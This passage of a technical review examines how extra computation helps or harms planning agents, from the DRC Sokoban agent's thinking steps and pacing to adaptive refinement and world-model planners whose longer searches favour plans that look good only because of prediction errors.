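A\* is a standard search algorithm that finds shortest solutions. It repeatedly picks the position with the lowest sum of moves made so far and estimated moves remaining, then generates every position one move away. This second step is called expanding a node. Taufeeque and colleagues estimated the remaining moves by adding up the distance from each box to its nearest target, ignoring walls. Their solver took between a few seconds and 15 minutes per level.

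If the DRC searched like A\*, it should need more thinking steps on levels where A\* expands more nodes. Taufeeque and colleagues found at most a weak correlation between the two. The levels that the DRC first solved with more thinking steps did have longer optimal solutions, but solution length doesn't determine how hard a level is for A\*, which can find some long solutions easily and may expand many nodes before finding a short one if many promising moves lead nowhere.

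This result is evidence only against a search that uses the same distance estimate as A\*. How much work A\* does depends heavily on that estimate. When a wall forces a long detour, the estimate is much too low, and A\* may expand thousands of useless nodes. A search whose estimate better accounted for the available routes would avoid many of them, so its effort would not track that of A\* either. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude with low confidence that the DRC does not search by comparing plans, and they mention that it might search with a different heuristic.

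Guez and colleagues also tested a tree search, guided by a small DRC, that solved 94% of the hard levels in 10 hours. A nine-layer DRC trained on medium levels solved 80% in less than 48 minutes without tree search. The two systems used different networks, so the difference doesn't measure what search adds, but it does show that many hard levels were still solvable with much more computation.

### Pacing

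The reconstructed agent sometimes walks in a circle near the start of a level without touching a box, which Taufeeque and colleagues call *pacing*. They define a *cycle* as any sequence of steps that begins and ends in the same game state. They recorded 13,702 cycles on medium validation levels after merging overlapping ones, and most began within the first five steps of the episode.

Pacing gives the network more ticks before it has to push a box, but the agent loses some reward by doing it. In an invented example, the agent places its four boxes on moves 10, 17, 24 and 30. With the rewards and discount that Taufeeque and colleagues use, its return is about 4.4. If it places three boxes on the same moves but gets the fourth stuck, its return by the 120-step limit is about −1.4. Stepping away and back before starting lowers these returns to about 4.0 and −1.5. If the agent would otherwise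 solve the level half the time, these two extra steps therefore help only if they raise its chance of success above about 55%.

The same calculation explains why the agent does not pace for six steps on every level. The thinking steps that the experimenters add carry no reward penalty. If six of them were penalized, the agent's average return in this example would fall from about 3.1 to 2.2, even though its solve rate would rise from 76.6% to 81.3%. Training on return therefore favours an agent that paces on some levels and starts immediately on others.

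Taufeeque and colleagues tested in several ways whether the agent paces in cycles to get more time to compute. First, they gave it six thinking steps at the start of each level, and about 75% of the cycles in the first five steps disappeared. The same intervention removed more than 60% of early cycles in DRC(1,1), a smaller network with one layer and one tick per time step.

They also waited until the agent was about to begin a cycle of length N, then gave it N thinking steps instead. In at least 60% of levels, the agent then spent at least 30 steps on the same path it would have taken after the cycle. In these cases, the extra updates were enough without the walking. An earlier account of the experiment, *Pacing Outside the Box* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024), reports a figure of 82% for the share of cycles that disappeared, which is a different measure from the share of paths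 that matched.

For the last test, the researchers trained new agents for 800 million steps with an added action for waiting. The penalty for moving was always 0.1, while the penalty for waiting was 0.05, 0.07, 0.09 or 0.1, with three training runs for each value. The agents waited more when the penalty for waiting was smaller, replacing much of their walking, while the total number of steps they spent in cycles, including waits, stayed roughly constant.

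Lowering the penalty for a wait from 0.1 to 0.05 gives the agent only slightly more reason to wait overall, because waiting also delays future rewards, which are discounted. If the agent expects a return of 4.4, a delay of one step reduces its discounted value by about 0.13. The total loss from a wait therefore falls only from about 0.23 to 0.18. Taufeeque and colleagues describe the performance of these agents as similar, although the share of levels they solved ranged from about 60% to 70%, a larger difference than the gain from thinking steps.

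Not all cycles give the agent useful extra computation. Once the agent has made a level unsolvable, it often walks in circles until time runs out, so the retraining analysis excludes cycles after the last box is placed. Indecision can also cause cycles. In one custom level with two equally good routes, the agent takes three steps to the right, returns to the start and goes left. A probe trained to detect whether the agent was in a cycle reached an F1 score of only 31%, compared with 12.8% for always answering yes, so the network may not clearly represent that it is in a cycle. It could have learned not to push a box while its route is unfinished, which would produce the cycles. Plans read from the hidden state improve faster during cycles than at other times, which fits this explanation.

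### Whether the gain is evidence of planning

The agent can already see the whole board, and the board does not change during thinking steps. Any benefit must therefore come from further processing of the same information, but that processing is not necessarily planning.

The empty hidden state may need a few updates to settle, whatever the level. This would explain why thinking steps help at the start and why the benefit flattens after about six. It does not explain why levels with longer solutions tend to need more thinking steps.

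A test by Bush and colleagues bears more directly on this explanation. They built levels with a corridor that has a box and a target at its far end. Another target lies at the entrance, with a second box beside it and the agent next to that box. Pushing the nearby box onto the entrance target gives the agent an immediate reward but blocks the corridor and makes the level unsolvable, so the agent has to push the box out of the way instead. They built 80 levels for each corridor length.

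| Corridor length | Thinking steps needed to solve at least half the levels |
|---:|---:|
| 2 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 |
| 14 | 3 |

The number of steps the network needs increases with the distance to the box at the far end of the corridor. If the network only needed to settle, the number should be the same for every corridor. Settling may still contribute to the gain on ordinary levels, and starting the network on an unrelated board would measure how much.

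Taufeeque and colleagues examined the network's weights and found that it extends routes from boxes and targets by a few squares per tick, so extra time allows longer routes to connect. By their definition, such a route can count as a plan even if the network built no other route. The corridor results therefore do not show that the agent compares different plans.

The agent also depends on the routes it has stored. In the same study, the researchers erased the information that 59 route-storing channels of the hidden state carried over from the previous step, but let the network recompute those channels from the current board. The solve rate fell by 57.6%. Erasing 37 randomly chosen route channels reduced it by 41.3%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 channels that do not store routes. The network therefore does not recompute everything on each move, so it is plausible that thinking steps help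 by giving it a better route to carry forward.

The agent may still solve some of the rescued levels by accident. Any change to the hidden state can send it down a different path, and among thousands of levels that it would otherwise fail, some of the new paths will succeed. But random changes would also make it fail levels that it would otherwise solve, and it solves more than three quarters of the medium levels without extra steps. Random disruption could therefore explain a single rescued level, but it is a poor explanation for a net gain of almost five percentage points.

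Even a reliable gain in the solve rate does not show which action improved, because the agent carries its changed hidden state into every later move. In the level where the agent cuts a box off from its target, its early push of another box may be harmless if it plays correctly afterward, and the mistake may come later. Single-decision replays from each move could identify the decision that made the difference.

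## Which decisions gain from extra computation

The DRC's gain from thinking steps is an average over thousands of levels, most of which it already solves without the extra steps. An agent that could identify which decisions need more computation might get the same benefit with far fewer steps.

### Planning during training and during play

MuZero uses tree search in both training and play. During training, the network learns to imitate the search's results, and the moves the search picks determine which positions the network learns from. After enough training, the network alone may find moves that used to require a search. Switching off the search in the trained program may then do little harm, even if the program would have been much weaker without search during training.

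Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, tested these uses of planning separately by changing or removing parts of MuZero. They concluded that planning helps most during learning. Shallow search trees did as well as more complex methods except on the hardest reasoning tasks, and planning only two steps ahead worked surprisingly well even in Go. They also found that planning alone is not enough for strong generalization.

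A higher score with more computation can therefore support three different claims, and each needs its own comparison.

| Claim | Comparison |
|---|---|
| Training with more steps produces a better agent | Different networks, each trained and tested with its own number of steps |
| A trained agent plays better when it gets more steps | One network, tested with different numbers of steps |
| A trained agent uses its steps where they help | One network, tested with the same total number of steps, distributed differently over its decisions |

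The thinking-step experiments on the DRC support the claim that a trained agent plays better with more steps, because the network's weights stay the same. They provide little evidence about whether the agent uses steps where they help, because the experimenters gave every level the same number. The agent's pacing hints that it does, because it takes extra time only on some levels.

### Training with more steps

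In *On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning*, Ghugare, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2026) varied computation without changing the number of parameters. Their networks apply one recurrent block N times, with the same weights each time, before choosing an action. Each network uses the same N for every decision.

The design was tested on 31 tasks. In Boxpick, an agent on a grid picks up boxes and carries them to targets. In Lights Out, pressing a switch flips its neighbours, and the agent must produce a given pattern. On the harder Boxpick and robot-manipulation tasks, increasing the number of computation steps from one to ten improved performance up to tenfold. In the grid and switch puzzles, performance often peaked at five steps.

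The researchers also compared the ten-step recurrent network with a deep residual network, which has separate weights for each layer. The residual network used about twice as much computation and five times as many parameters. On the hardest Boxpick task, both networks solved about 99% of the training tasks, while an ordinary feed-forward network about as large as the recurrent one solved 34%. On a 4 × 5 Lights Out board, the recurrent network solved 72%, the residual network 0.3% and the feed-forward network 1.6%. The amount of computation cannot explain the Lights Out result, since the residual network used more. Repeating the same operation may suit a puzzle that is solved by applying one rule many times.

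The longer tasks tested generalization. In one version of Boxpick, the agents trained on boards with one or two boxes out of place and were tested on boards with every box out of place. In another, they learned to move boxes between neighbouring quarters of the board and were tested on moving them between diagonally opposite quarters. The recurrent network beat the feed-forward network on all the longer tasks and beat the residual network on four of them.

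Ghugare and colleagues also prove that, for some tasks, any policy with too little computing time may be optimal on the training tasks but will be arbitrarily bad on infinitely many longer ones. The proof constructs its own tasks, so it does not establish whether Boxpick or Sokoban has this property.

A network that computes for longer may learn more from the same experience, or it may play better during training and so collect more useful experience. To separate these effects, the researchers trained a passive network on data that an active network collected. The largest improvement came when the active network used one step and the passive network used five, so data from a poor one-step player was nearly enough to train a good player. When the active network used five steps and the passive network used one, the passive network did worse than a one-step network that collected its own data.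 Most of the benefit here comes from what the extra steps allow the network to learn, whereas in MuZero the search also supplies training targets.

The benefit of extra computation varies over an episode. Ghugare and colleagues replaced a five-step network with a one-step network for a few moves and calculated how much value was lost. On successful Boxpick episodes, the loss peaked in the first half and fell towards zero as the last boxes reached their places. But the two networks had different weights, so the loss reflects their training as well as the number of steps. None of these experiments shows a single network choosing how long to compute.

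### What an average can hide

In *Learning When to Think*, Salla and Stepputtis (2026) give an example with four equally common situations. In three of them, the best action is obvious, and the agent gets a value of 1 after any number of steps. In the fourth, its value after d steps is d/4, so it needs four steps to reach 1.

The average value is 0.8125 with one step in every situation and 1 with four, a gain of 0.1875. All of this gain comes from the one hard situation, where the value rises by 0.75. The other three situations gain nothing, so nine of the twelve extra steps are wasted. An agent that uses four steps only in the hard situation also gets an average value of 1, with an average of 1.75 steps. If it used the same average number of steps without regard to the situation, it could get at most about 0.859.

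They extend this to any share ε of hard decisions. Suppose an easy decision needs one step and a hard one needs K, and stopping a hard decision after d steps loses at least Δ(1 − d/K). An ideal agent needs b = 1 + ε(K − 1) steps on average. Any schedule that ignores the situation and uses no more than b steps on average loses at least

εΔ(1 − b/K) = ε(1 − ε)Δ(K − 1)/K

The guaranteed advantage of choosing well which decisions get extra computation is greatest when half the decisions are hard, and it disappears when all of them are equally difficult. This result assumes that the agent can recognize the hard decisions, which a real agent has to learn to do.

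Salla and Stepputtis trained such an agent, with a network that repeats one block up to eight times per decision. They call each repetition a refinement, although it updates the network's internal representation rather than an explicit sequence of actions. After each refinement, a separate output determines whether the network stops. Training treats the number of refinements and the chosen action as a single decision, so the reward reinforces or discourages both. A small penalty discourages long computation.

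An experiment on PickCube, a simulated task in which a robot arm picks up a cube, measured how the later return changed when the agent made two more refinements than it had chosen.

| Phase | Share of decisions | Average refinements chosen | Gain from two more |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Approaching the cube | 56.1% | 1.8 | 0.005 |
| Grasping | 14.6% | 5.7 | 0.046 |
| Lifting | 14.6% | 4.9 | 0.038 |
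| Stabilizing or recovering | 14.7% | 6.2 | 0.053 |

The average gain over all decisions is about 0.023. The approach phase accounts for more than half the decisions but only about 12% of that gain. The agent computes longest in the phases where computation helps most, so it has learned something about where extra computation is useful. But it still stops too early in those phases, since two more refinements would help about ten times as much there as during the approach.

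Salla and Stepputtis kept the trained network but replaced the agent's own stopping rule with one that set the number of refinements from the simulator's information about contact and the phase of the task. The score on PickCube rose from 0.493 to 0.676. A separately trained network that could use up to eight refinements on every decision scored 0.474. The agent's own rule therefore improved on that network by only about 9% as much as the simulator-based rule did.

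### Removing refinements

To test whether the agent relies on the long computations it chooses, Salla and Stepputtis cut them short. They selected the decisions with the most refinements, roughly a quarter to a third of the total, and forced the agent to act after one refinement. As a control, they did the same to an equal number of randomly chosen decisions. On the nine tasks where the agent beat a comparable network with a fixed number of refinements, the targeted cuts lowered the score by 0.089 on average and the random cuts by 0.043.

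This comparison favours the targeted cuts because they remove more computation. Cutting a decision to one refinement removes seven refinements if it started with eight, but one if it started with two. On PickCube, a targeted cut removed 4.80 refinements on average and a random cut 2.47. The larger drop might therefore result from the amount of computation removed rather than from the choice of decisions.

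The *equal-work control* cuts refinements from randomly chosen decisions until it has removed as many as the targeted cuts did. If necessary, it makes a smaller cut to the last decision so that the totals match. The table gives the drop in score on all twelve tasks.

| Task | Targeted cuts | Random, equal number | Random, equal work | Targeted minus equal work |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PickCube | 0.106 | 0.039 | 0.084 | 0.022 |
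| AntMaze, less varied version | 0.017 | −0.003 | −0.004 | 0.021 |
| StackCube | 0.115 | 0.045 | 0.095 | 0.020 |
| AntMaze | 0.085 | 0.023 | 0.066 | 0.018 |
| RTE (text classification) | 0.050 | 0.014 | 0.035 | 0.015 |
| FourRooms | 0.119 | 0.040 | 0.112 | 0.007 |
| RareEvent | 0.003 | −0.002 | −0.003 | 0.007 |
| Scene | 0.195 | 0.121 | 0.191 | 0.003 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.025 | 0.011 | 0.022 | 0.003 |
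| DistShift | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Cube | 0.209 | 0.140 | 0.212 | −0.003 |
| Puzzle | 0.211 | 0.155 | 0.214 | −0.004 |

With equal computation, the average difference on the nine tasks falls from 0.046 to 0.012. The targeted cuts still hurt performance more on seven of the twelve tasks. There is no real difference on HalfCheetah, Scene, Cube and Puzzle. On DistShift, the agent always stops after one refinement, so there are no later refinements to remove.

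The equal-work control is also biased, but in the opposite direction. On PickCube, the targeted cuts affect 35% of decisions. To remove the same number of refinements, the control has to cut about 68% of all decisions at random, including about 68% of the targeted ones. Assuming the losses from separate cuts add up, the control would lose about 0.072 even if only the targeted decisions mattered, so the difference could be at most 0.034. The measured difference of 0.022 is well over half of that maximum, so the benefit on PickCube is strongly concentrated in the decisions with long computations.

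The result on Cube is quite different. If we again assume that only the targeted decisions matter, the control, which cuts about 49% of decisions, should lose about 0.10, but it lost 0.21. A refinement on Cube appears to be worth about as much on one decision as on another. The agent makes 5.2 refinements per decision and depends on them for almost every decision.

A large drop shows that the agent relies on its refinements, but not that a good agent would need them. The network has a separate action output for each number of refinements, and training directly adjusts only the output that the agent used. In situations where the agent almost always continues refining, the output after one refinement has had little training. It may therefore produce bad actions even if a network trained to act at once could have chosen well.

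FourRooms, a navigation task on a grid, illustrates the difference. The cuts do considerable damage there, yet the agent scores 0.951, below the 0.973 of a network trained with eight refinements. The agent probably stops too soon, since it averages only 2.4 refinements, while another learned stopping method averages 6.8 and scores higher. The agent scored below a fixed-length network with the same average computation in all twenty training settings that Salla and Stepputtis tried.

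In RareEvent, where the arm has to stack cubes that may slip or be misaligned, extra refinements seem to hurt. A network trained with only one refinement scores 0.634, compared with 0.592 for the adaptive agent. The adaptive agent outperforms the network selected under the eight-refinement limit mostly because of its additional training to predict returns. Turning on the learned stopping rule changes the score by only 0.002.

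The agent's advantage over fixed-length networks also depends on which network it is compared with. The agent averages 3.3 refinements and outperforms the networks tuned for a limit of eight on nine tasks. Compared with the best fixed-length network at any limit up to eight, it does better on seven tasks, ties on one and does worse on four. On PickCube, its lead shrinks from 0.0185 to 0.0015 when the comparison is with a network trained with four refinements. Much of the original lead therefore came from the eight-refinement network's weaker performance, not from the agent's choice of when to compute.

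A comparison within one trained network gives more direct evidence of how the agent distributes its computation. Salla and Stepputtis replaced the stopping output with a random rule that ignores the situation, and tuned the rule's stopping probability. On StackCube, the random rule averaged 3.55 refinements and scored 0.416, while the learned rule averaged 3.77 and scored 0.458. The small difference in computation is unlikely to explain the gap in scores. However, the random rule also makes the agent act after numbers of refinements that it seldom used in that situation during training.

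They propose a cleaner test that they did not run. It would record how many refinements the agent makes in each of a set of saved situations, then shuffle those numbers among the situations. This keeps the total computation the same and changes only how it is distributed. If the same later policy follows each shuffled decision, any loss would come from computing at the wrong moments, except that, as with the cuts, some of it might come from action outputs that have had little training.

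The network's own value predictions cannot replace these tests. The network predicts a value after each refinement, and Salla and Stepputtis train all these predictions toward the same observed return, however many refinements the agent used. Suppose the action after one refinement always earns 0, the action after two always earns 1, and the agent uses each half the time. Both predictions become 0.5, so the predicted gain from the second refinement is 0, although the true gain is 1. A rule that stopped when the predicted gain was small scored 0.443 on PickCube, well below the learned rule.

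### Choosing a search budget while the game continues

Muppidi and colleagues trained a small network, the *gate*, to decide how long an existing AlphaZero-style planner should search. The planner's weights stay fixed. The gate's inputs are the game, some of the planner's internal features and the planner's value estimate for the current state. In Pac-Man, Tetris and Snake, the gate sets the search length to between one and four frames. While the search runs, the planner's policy network supplies moves without searching. On the last frame, the planner plays the move chosen by the search.

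The search budget per frame is equal for every choice, as noted earlier, so the gate cannot win by using more simulations. It beat the best fixed budget in all three games:

| Game | Best fixed budget | Score with best fixed budget | Score with gate |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Pac-Man | 3 frames | 2,149 | 2,370 |
| Tetris | 3 frames | 27.6 | 45.6 |
| Snake | 1 frame | 14.91 | 16.54 |

Muppidi and colleagues also tested Hex and Go with a limited clock, where the position doesn't change while the player thinks, but each simulation uses up time. The gate's average expected score was 0.58 in Hex and 0.59 in Go, compared with 0.46 and 0.51 for the best alternatives. With little time left, the gate mostly chose the shortest searches, and with more time it chose long ones much more often.

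In Tetris, the gate searches briefly when the board is almost empty and usually longer when it is crowded, where a misplaced piece matters more. It never chooses three frames, although that is the best fixed budget. In Snake, it searches for three frames more often when the snake has few safe ways to continue. Right after the snake eats and grows, the share of three-frame searches rises from 3.2% to 13.5%.

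In Pac-Man, the gate searches longest when the nearest ghost is far away and reacts at once when a ghost is close. A good move may matter more near a ghost, but waiting for it is also more dangerous. The gate therefore learns to search longer when the benefit is worth the delay, which need not be on the hardest decisions.

These results are good evidence that choosing the budget by situation improves play with a fixed planner. They do not isolate the value of allocating simulations, because during a longer search the agent also makes more moves without search, and the searched move comes later. A gate that chose budgets at random did worse than the fixed budgets, so varying the budget is not enough to improve play. But the random gate chose all budgets equally often, while the trained gate chose some more often than others. Shuffling the trained gate's choices across situations would control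 for this difference.

An agent can also use uncertainty about its immediate action to decide whether to plan. In *When to Plan* (2026), Labiosa and Hanna trained a controller to choose between an immediate action and plans of different lengths in navigation tasks. Several networks propose the immediate action. The controller receives a measure of their uncertainty, along with the distance to the goal, its previous choice and a short history of all three. The agent with this controller reached goals faster than agents that always reacted or always planned, and the uncertainty measure and the history were the controller's most important inputs.

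The decisions that gain from planning can change as the agent learns. When Labiosa and Hanna trained the quick networks to imitate the planner's solutions, the controller planned less and less and eventually relied on immediate actions. MuZero's network similarly learns from its search.

Both controllers need a planner that usually chooses better actions when it searches longer. Muppidi and colleagues confirmed this for their planner, which searches with a perfect simulator of the game. With a learned world model, a longer search can instead find plans that look good only because of the model's errors, so a controller that allows more search may lead to a worse action.

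## When the planner's own score improves and its action gets worse

Researchers have measured how often a longer search in a learned world model replaces a working plan with one that has a better predicted outcome but fails. They have also tested ways to prevent this.

### How a trajectory optimiser plans

The experiments mostly use world models that learned from images. The goal is also an image, such as a picture of a block in its target position. The planner's score is a cost, so lower is better. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, test a standard planner of this kind, which works as follows:

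1. An encoder converts the current image and the goal image into lists of numbers, called latent states.
2. The planner samples 300 sequences of 25 actions from a normal distribution.
3. For each sequence, the world model predicts the latent state after every five actions.
4. The cost of a sequence is the squared distance between its predicted final state and the goal state.
5. The planner keeps the 30 sequences with the lowest costs and fits a new normal distribution to them.
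6. It samples 300 new sequences from this distribution and repeats the process, usually for 30 refinements.

This is the *cross-entropy method*. The final plan is the average of the last 30 sequences the planner kept. The agent can execute the whole plan, or it can execute only the first few actions and then plan again from a new image (*replanning*).

### Why the search favours overestimated plans

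Suppose the planner has found a plan that will end 5 units from the goal, and all other plans will end 10 units away. The model predicts these distances correctly, except that for one in a hundred of the worse plans it predicts a distance of 2. The planner picks the plan with the lowest predicted distance.

| Bad plans examined | Chance of picking a bad plan | Average predicted distance of the choice | Average true distance |
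|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 9.6% | 4.7 | 5.5 |
| 100 | 63.4% | 3.1 | 8.2 |
| 300 | 95.1% | 2.1 | 9.8 |

As the planner examines more plans, it gives its chosen plan a higher score, but the plan's actual outcome gets worse. *Search or Scoring?* (2026) uses the term *optimizer's curse* for the tendency of the best of many noisy estimates to be too favourable.

The optimizer's curse alone does not make a longer search harmful. If true distances and prediction errors both follow normal distributions, and the errors have the same spread for every plan, then plans with lower predicted distances are also better on average. A longer search therefore finds better plans, although their true distances tend to be larger than predicted. In the example above, a longer search does harm because the errors are rare and very large, so the lowest predictions all belong to bad plans.

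Refinement makes the planner more likely to find such errors. Once the planner keeps an underestimated plan, it samples similar plans, which the model is likely to misjudge in the same way. Pham and Bera (2026) point out in *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* that the optimiser concentrates on action sequences that the model's errors make look better than they are, even if such errors are rare in the training data.

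### Wall, Cube and PushT

In the Wall task, an agent has to move from one room to another through a door. *Knowing When to Stop Thinking* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested a planner on this task with DINO-WM, a world model built on a pretrained image encoder. Across 250 starts, success peaked at 57.6% after 11 refinements and fell to 35.6% after 30, while the predicted cost kept falling.

A drop of 22 percentage points over 250 starts is unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers identified the peak after seeing the results, which tends to exaggerate it, but Tian and colleagues found almost the same curve on 148 problems. Success fell from 56% after 11 refinements to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. The typical distance between where the plans really ended and the goal also began to rise after the eleventh refinement.

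With DINO-WM and the same search method, success on PushT levels off and is still 85.2% after 30 refinements. The decline on Wall therefore isn't a general property of the search method or of this type of model.

Cube, a task in which a robot arm moves a cube, lies between the two. With a smaller world model called LeWM, Zhang and colleagues measured 71.3% success with 10 refinements and 61.0% with 30, in 150 episodes each. Tian and colleagues found a smaller decline, from 68% to 64% on 200 problems, so the size of the drop on Cube is uncertain.

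These averages hide many gains and losses on individual problems. Tian and colleagues executed the plan after every refinement and counted the problems that an earlier plan solved but the final plan did not. The table gives their results for the cross-entropy method.

| World model and task | Solved after some refinement | Failed by the final plan | Share lost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DINO-WM, Wall | 122 | 64 | 52% |
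| LeWM, Reacher | 137 | 64 | 47% |
| LeWM, Cube | 152 | 25 | 16% |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | 104 | 15 | 14% |
| LeWM, PushT | 178 | 15 | 8% |
| LeWM, TwoRoom | 165 | 12 | 7% |
| JEPA-WM, PushT | 48 | 3 | 6% |
| DINO-WM, PushT | 46 | 0 | 0% |
| DINO-WM, PointMaze | 50 | 0 | 0% |

With DINO-WM on Wall, the planner found a working plan at some point on 82% of the problems, compared with the 56% it solved at the best fixed number of refinements. Some of these successes were probably lucky, since each problem had 30 chances to count as solved. On Wall and Cube, failed final plans had a lower predicted cost than earlier successful ones wherever the researchers could compare the two.

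They traced the failures on Wall to an error in the training data. In the images, the agent moves two units for each unit of action, but in the recorded positions it moves only one. The model learned both rates, so it predicts only half the true change in position for each action, and the search finds plans with actions that are too large. Retraining the model on corrected positions raised success after 30 refinements from 39% to 82%. In a smaller test, the same retraining with the uncorrected positions reached only 42%, so the improvement came from the correction rather than the retraining itself.

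Tian and colleagues also compared the candidates' predicted and true costs at two points in the search on Wall. After 10 refinements, a difference in predicted cost between two candidates corresponded to a true difference about 85% as large. After 20, the true difference was only 44% as large. The candidates become more alike as the search continues, so prediction error accounts for more of the remaining differences in predicted cost.

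### Why a stopping rule misses the peak

An obvious remedy is to stop the search when it no longer makes progress. Zhang and colleagues tested a rule that tracks Eₙ, the average cost of the candidates kept after n refinements, smoothed over recent refinements. Its relative improvement is

qₙ = (Eₙ₋₁ − Eₙ) / |Eₙ₋₁|

The planner makes at least three refinements and stops once q has been below 0.01 twice in a row. If the smoothed cost falls from 2.00 to 1.99 and then to 1.98, each improvement is about 0.5%, so the search ends.

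The rule works where success levels off. On PushT with DINO-WM, it used an average of 26.4 refinements instead of 30, with the same success rate. It saved more with TD-MPC2, a planner that includes learned values in its score. Across 19 simulated control tasks, TD-MPC2 with the rule averaged 3.8 refinements and kept 98.9% of the return it got with the best fixed number.

On Wall, the rule ran for 29.0 refinements on average and reached 36.4% success, barely better than using no rule. It missed the peak because the predicted cost was still falling. In Tian and colleagues' experiments, the predicted cost of the plan fell at least thirtyfold during the search. Spread evenly over 30 refinements, that is a drop of about 11% per refinement, far above the 1% threshold.

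Zhang and colleagues prove that a better threshold cannot fix this in general. They construct two problems in which the predicted costs are identical after every refinement. Success peaks early and then declines in the first problem, while the planner needs many refinements to succeed in the second. Any rule that uses only the costs treats the two problems alike, so it does badly on at least one of them. The researchers did not establish that Wall or Cube contains such a pair.

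They also added a check to the rule. Their world model can make several slightly different predictions for the same plan, and the planner stopped if these differed from each other much more than they had earlier in the search. On Cube, the best setting reached 68.7% success, below the 71.3% with 10 refinements. On PushT, a looser setting stopped the search too early, and success fell to 69.3%, compared with 92% or more without the added check.

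### Extra updates for one decision

These experiments change the number of refinements for whole searches or episodes, whereas Chen's PushT replays change the number of updates for a single decision. The planner succeeded from 9 of the 16 starting points with 4 updates, from 8 with 8 updates and from 7 with 12. No episode that failed with 4 updates succeeded with more.

All the changes occurred in one scene, which Chen tested with two related world models:

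| World model | Updates | Cost of the selected plan | Outcome |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Original | 4 | 19.7 | Success after 25 actions |
| Original | 8 or 12 | 10.3 | Failure |
| Variant | 4 or 8 | 21.7 | Success after 22 actions |
| Variant | 12 | 7.5 | Failure |

The planner always returns the lowest-cost plan it has scored, so more updates cannot raise the selected cost. The lower costs in the table are therefore not independent evidence that the plans were better. With the original model, the block's final angle was within tolerance after both 4 and 12 updates, but the task also requires the block and the pusher to be close to their target positions.

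The experiment is too small to show how often extra updates do harm. Chen, the sole author, tested only eight scenes of one task, and only two outcomes differ between 4 and 12 updates. Even if those two outcomes were independent, they would change in the same direction half the time by chance. The failures might come from wrong predictions, from a poor measure of distance to the goal, or from decisions later in the episode, and Chen does not claim to know which.

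### Recognising a good candidate

A planner has to identify which of its candidate actions will work, even if it doesn't refine them repeatedly. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Beyond Visual Quality* with a *world action model*, which generates a sequence of actions together with an image of the predicted result. The model, Cosmos Policy, controls a robot in simulated kitchens and predicts a return for each sequence.

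The researchers took one decision from each of 64 episodes across four tasks and sampled 16 candidates for each. For each candidate, they restored the simulator to the same state, executed the candidate's 32 actions and let the same policy finish the episode. They could then compare ways of choosing among the same 16 candidates.

| Choice among the 16 candidates | Success |
|---|---:|
| Uniform random choice | 50.2% |
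| Highest learned value | 51.6% |
| Predicted image most similar to the current one | 50.0% |
| Most progress according to a vision-language model | 50.0% |
| Oracle that knows the outcomes | 59.4% |

The oracle's advantage over a random choice is 9.2 percentage points (95% range 3.8 to 15.2). The learned value's advantage is 1.4 points (−2.8 to 5.8), so it may be zero. This advantage also depends on a single decision where two or more candidates tied for the highest value. Breaking that tie at random lowers the success rate to 50.3%.

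The choice among the 16 candidates mattered at only 13 of the 64 decisions. At the rest, either all the candidates succeeded (25 decisions) or all failed (26 decisions). At the 13 where the choice mattered, choosing by the learned value gave a successful candidate 8 times, compared with an average of about 7.1 for random choice. In a separate test on 48 early decisions, choosing by the learned value succeeded 66.7% of the time, slightly below the 68.9% for random choice, while the oracle succeeded 79.2% of the time.

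The oracle is an upper bound, and perhaps a loose one. A candidate can succeed partly because the policy happens to act well later in the episode, and the oracle's result includes that luck. No score computed only from the candidate and its predicted result could reliably match it. But luck may not explain much of the gap between the planner and the oracle, and sampling more candidates will not close that gap if the planner's score does not identify the good ones.

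In *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, Zhang and Li (2026) looked for the source of such errors in trajectory optimisers by executing the candidates from the last refinement of a short search. In PointMaze, where the agent moves a ball through a maze, 130 of 144 searches contained a successful candidate, but the planner ranked a successful one first in only 81.

They then replaced each predicted final state with the encoding of the state the candidate actually reached. On a scale where 0 means always picking the best candidate and 1 means picking at random, the error on PointMaze fell from 0.61 to 0.06, so the planner's mistakes there came mostly from wrong predictions. On PushT, the error fell only from 0.58 to 0.53. Even a perfect world model would barely help on that task, because distance between encoded images is a poor guide to which candidate will succeed.

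### Overthinking in recurrent puzzle solvers

Recurrent networks can also get worse with more computation, even though they have no explicit objective to minimise. Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021), in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, trained recurrent networks on small mazes, easy chess puzzles and a simple calculation on strings of bits. The networks could solve harder problems when they ran for more iterations than in training.

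Bansal, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, found that their recurrent networks gave worse answers after too many iterations, which they called *overthinking*. To prevent this, they gave the network the original problem again at every iteration, so that it could not lose that information. They also trained it to make progress from partly finished solutions, regardless of how many iterations it had already run. With these changes, networks could run much longer without their answers getting worse, and they solved much larger problems.

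Overthinking produces the same rise and fall in success as Wall, but the cause is different. A trajectory optimiser gets better at minimising a faulty cost. An overthinking network has no such cost, and its hidden state probably drifts into patterns that its training never corrected. The same drift may explain why the DRC stops solving a few Sokoban levels after very long thinking. The DRC is less likely to be forgetting the problem, because it receives the encoded board at every tick.

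### Where longer searches help, and what prevents the harm

Many planners benefit from a longer search. Zhang and Li compared a short search of 5 refinements with 64 candidates each to the standard search of 30 refinements with 300 candidates each. Without replanning, the standard search raised success on PushT from 12.5% to 67.4% with JEPA-WM, a world model related to DINO-WM. On Wall, it raised success from 27.1% to 73.6% with JEPA-WM and from 16.0% to 64.6% with their version of DINO-WM.

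The Wall results are consistent with the earlier decline. The short search used fewer candidates as well as fewer refinements, and performance could have peaked at a budget between the two tested. The comparison does show that stopping very early can reduce performance more than stopping too late.

Some failures also come from too little search rather than bad predictions. *IMWM* (2026) describes a test that replaced the learned dynamics with the true ones and kept the same cost function and search budget. The planner barely improved, and on one task it did slightly worse. In these cases a better model would not be enough, but a larger or better-directed search might help.

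Replanning limits the damage from a bad plan. In PointMaze, JEPA-WM's success rate rose from 77.1% to 91.0% when the agent planned again after every five actions. A high success rate with replanning can therefore hide poor individual decisions. On Wall, the standard procedure for DINO-WM stops each search after 10 refinements, just before the decline begins, and reaches 88% success by the second plan.

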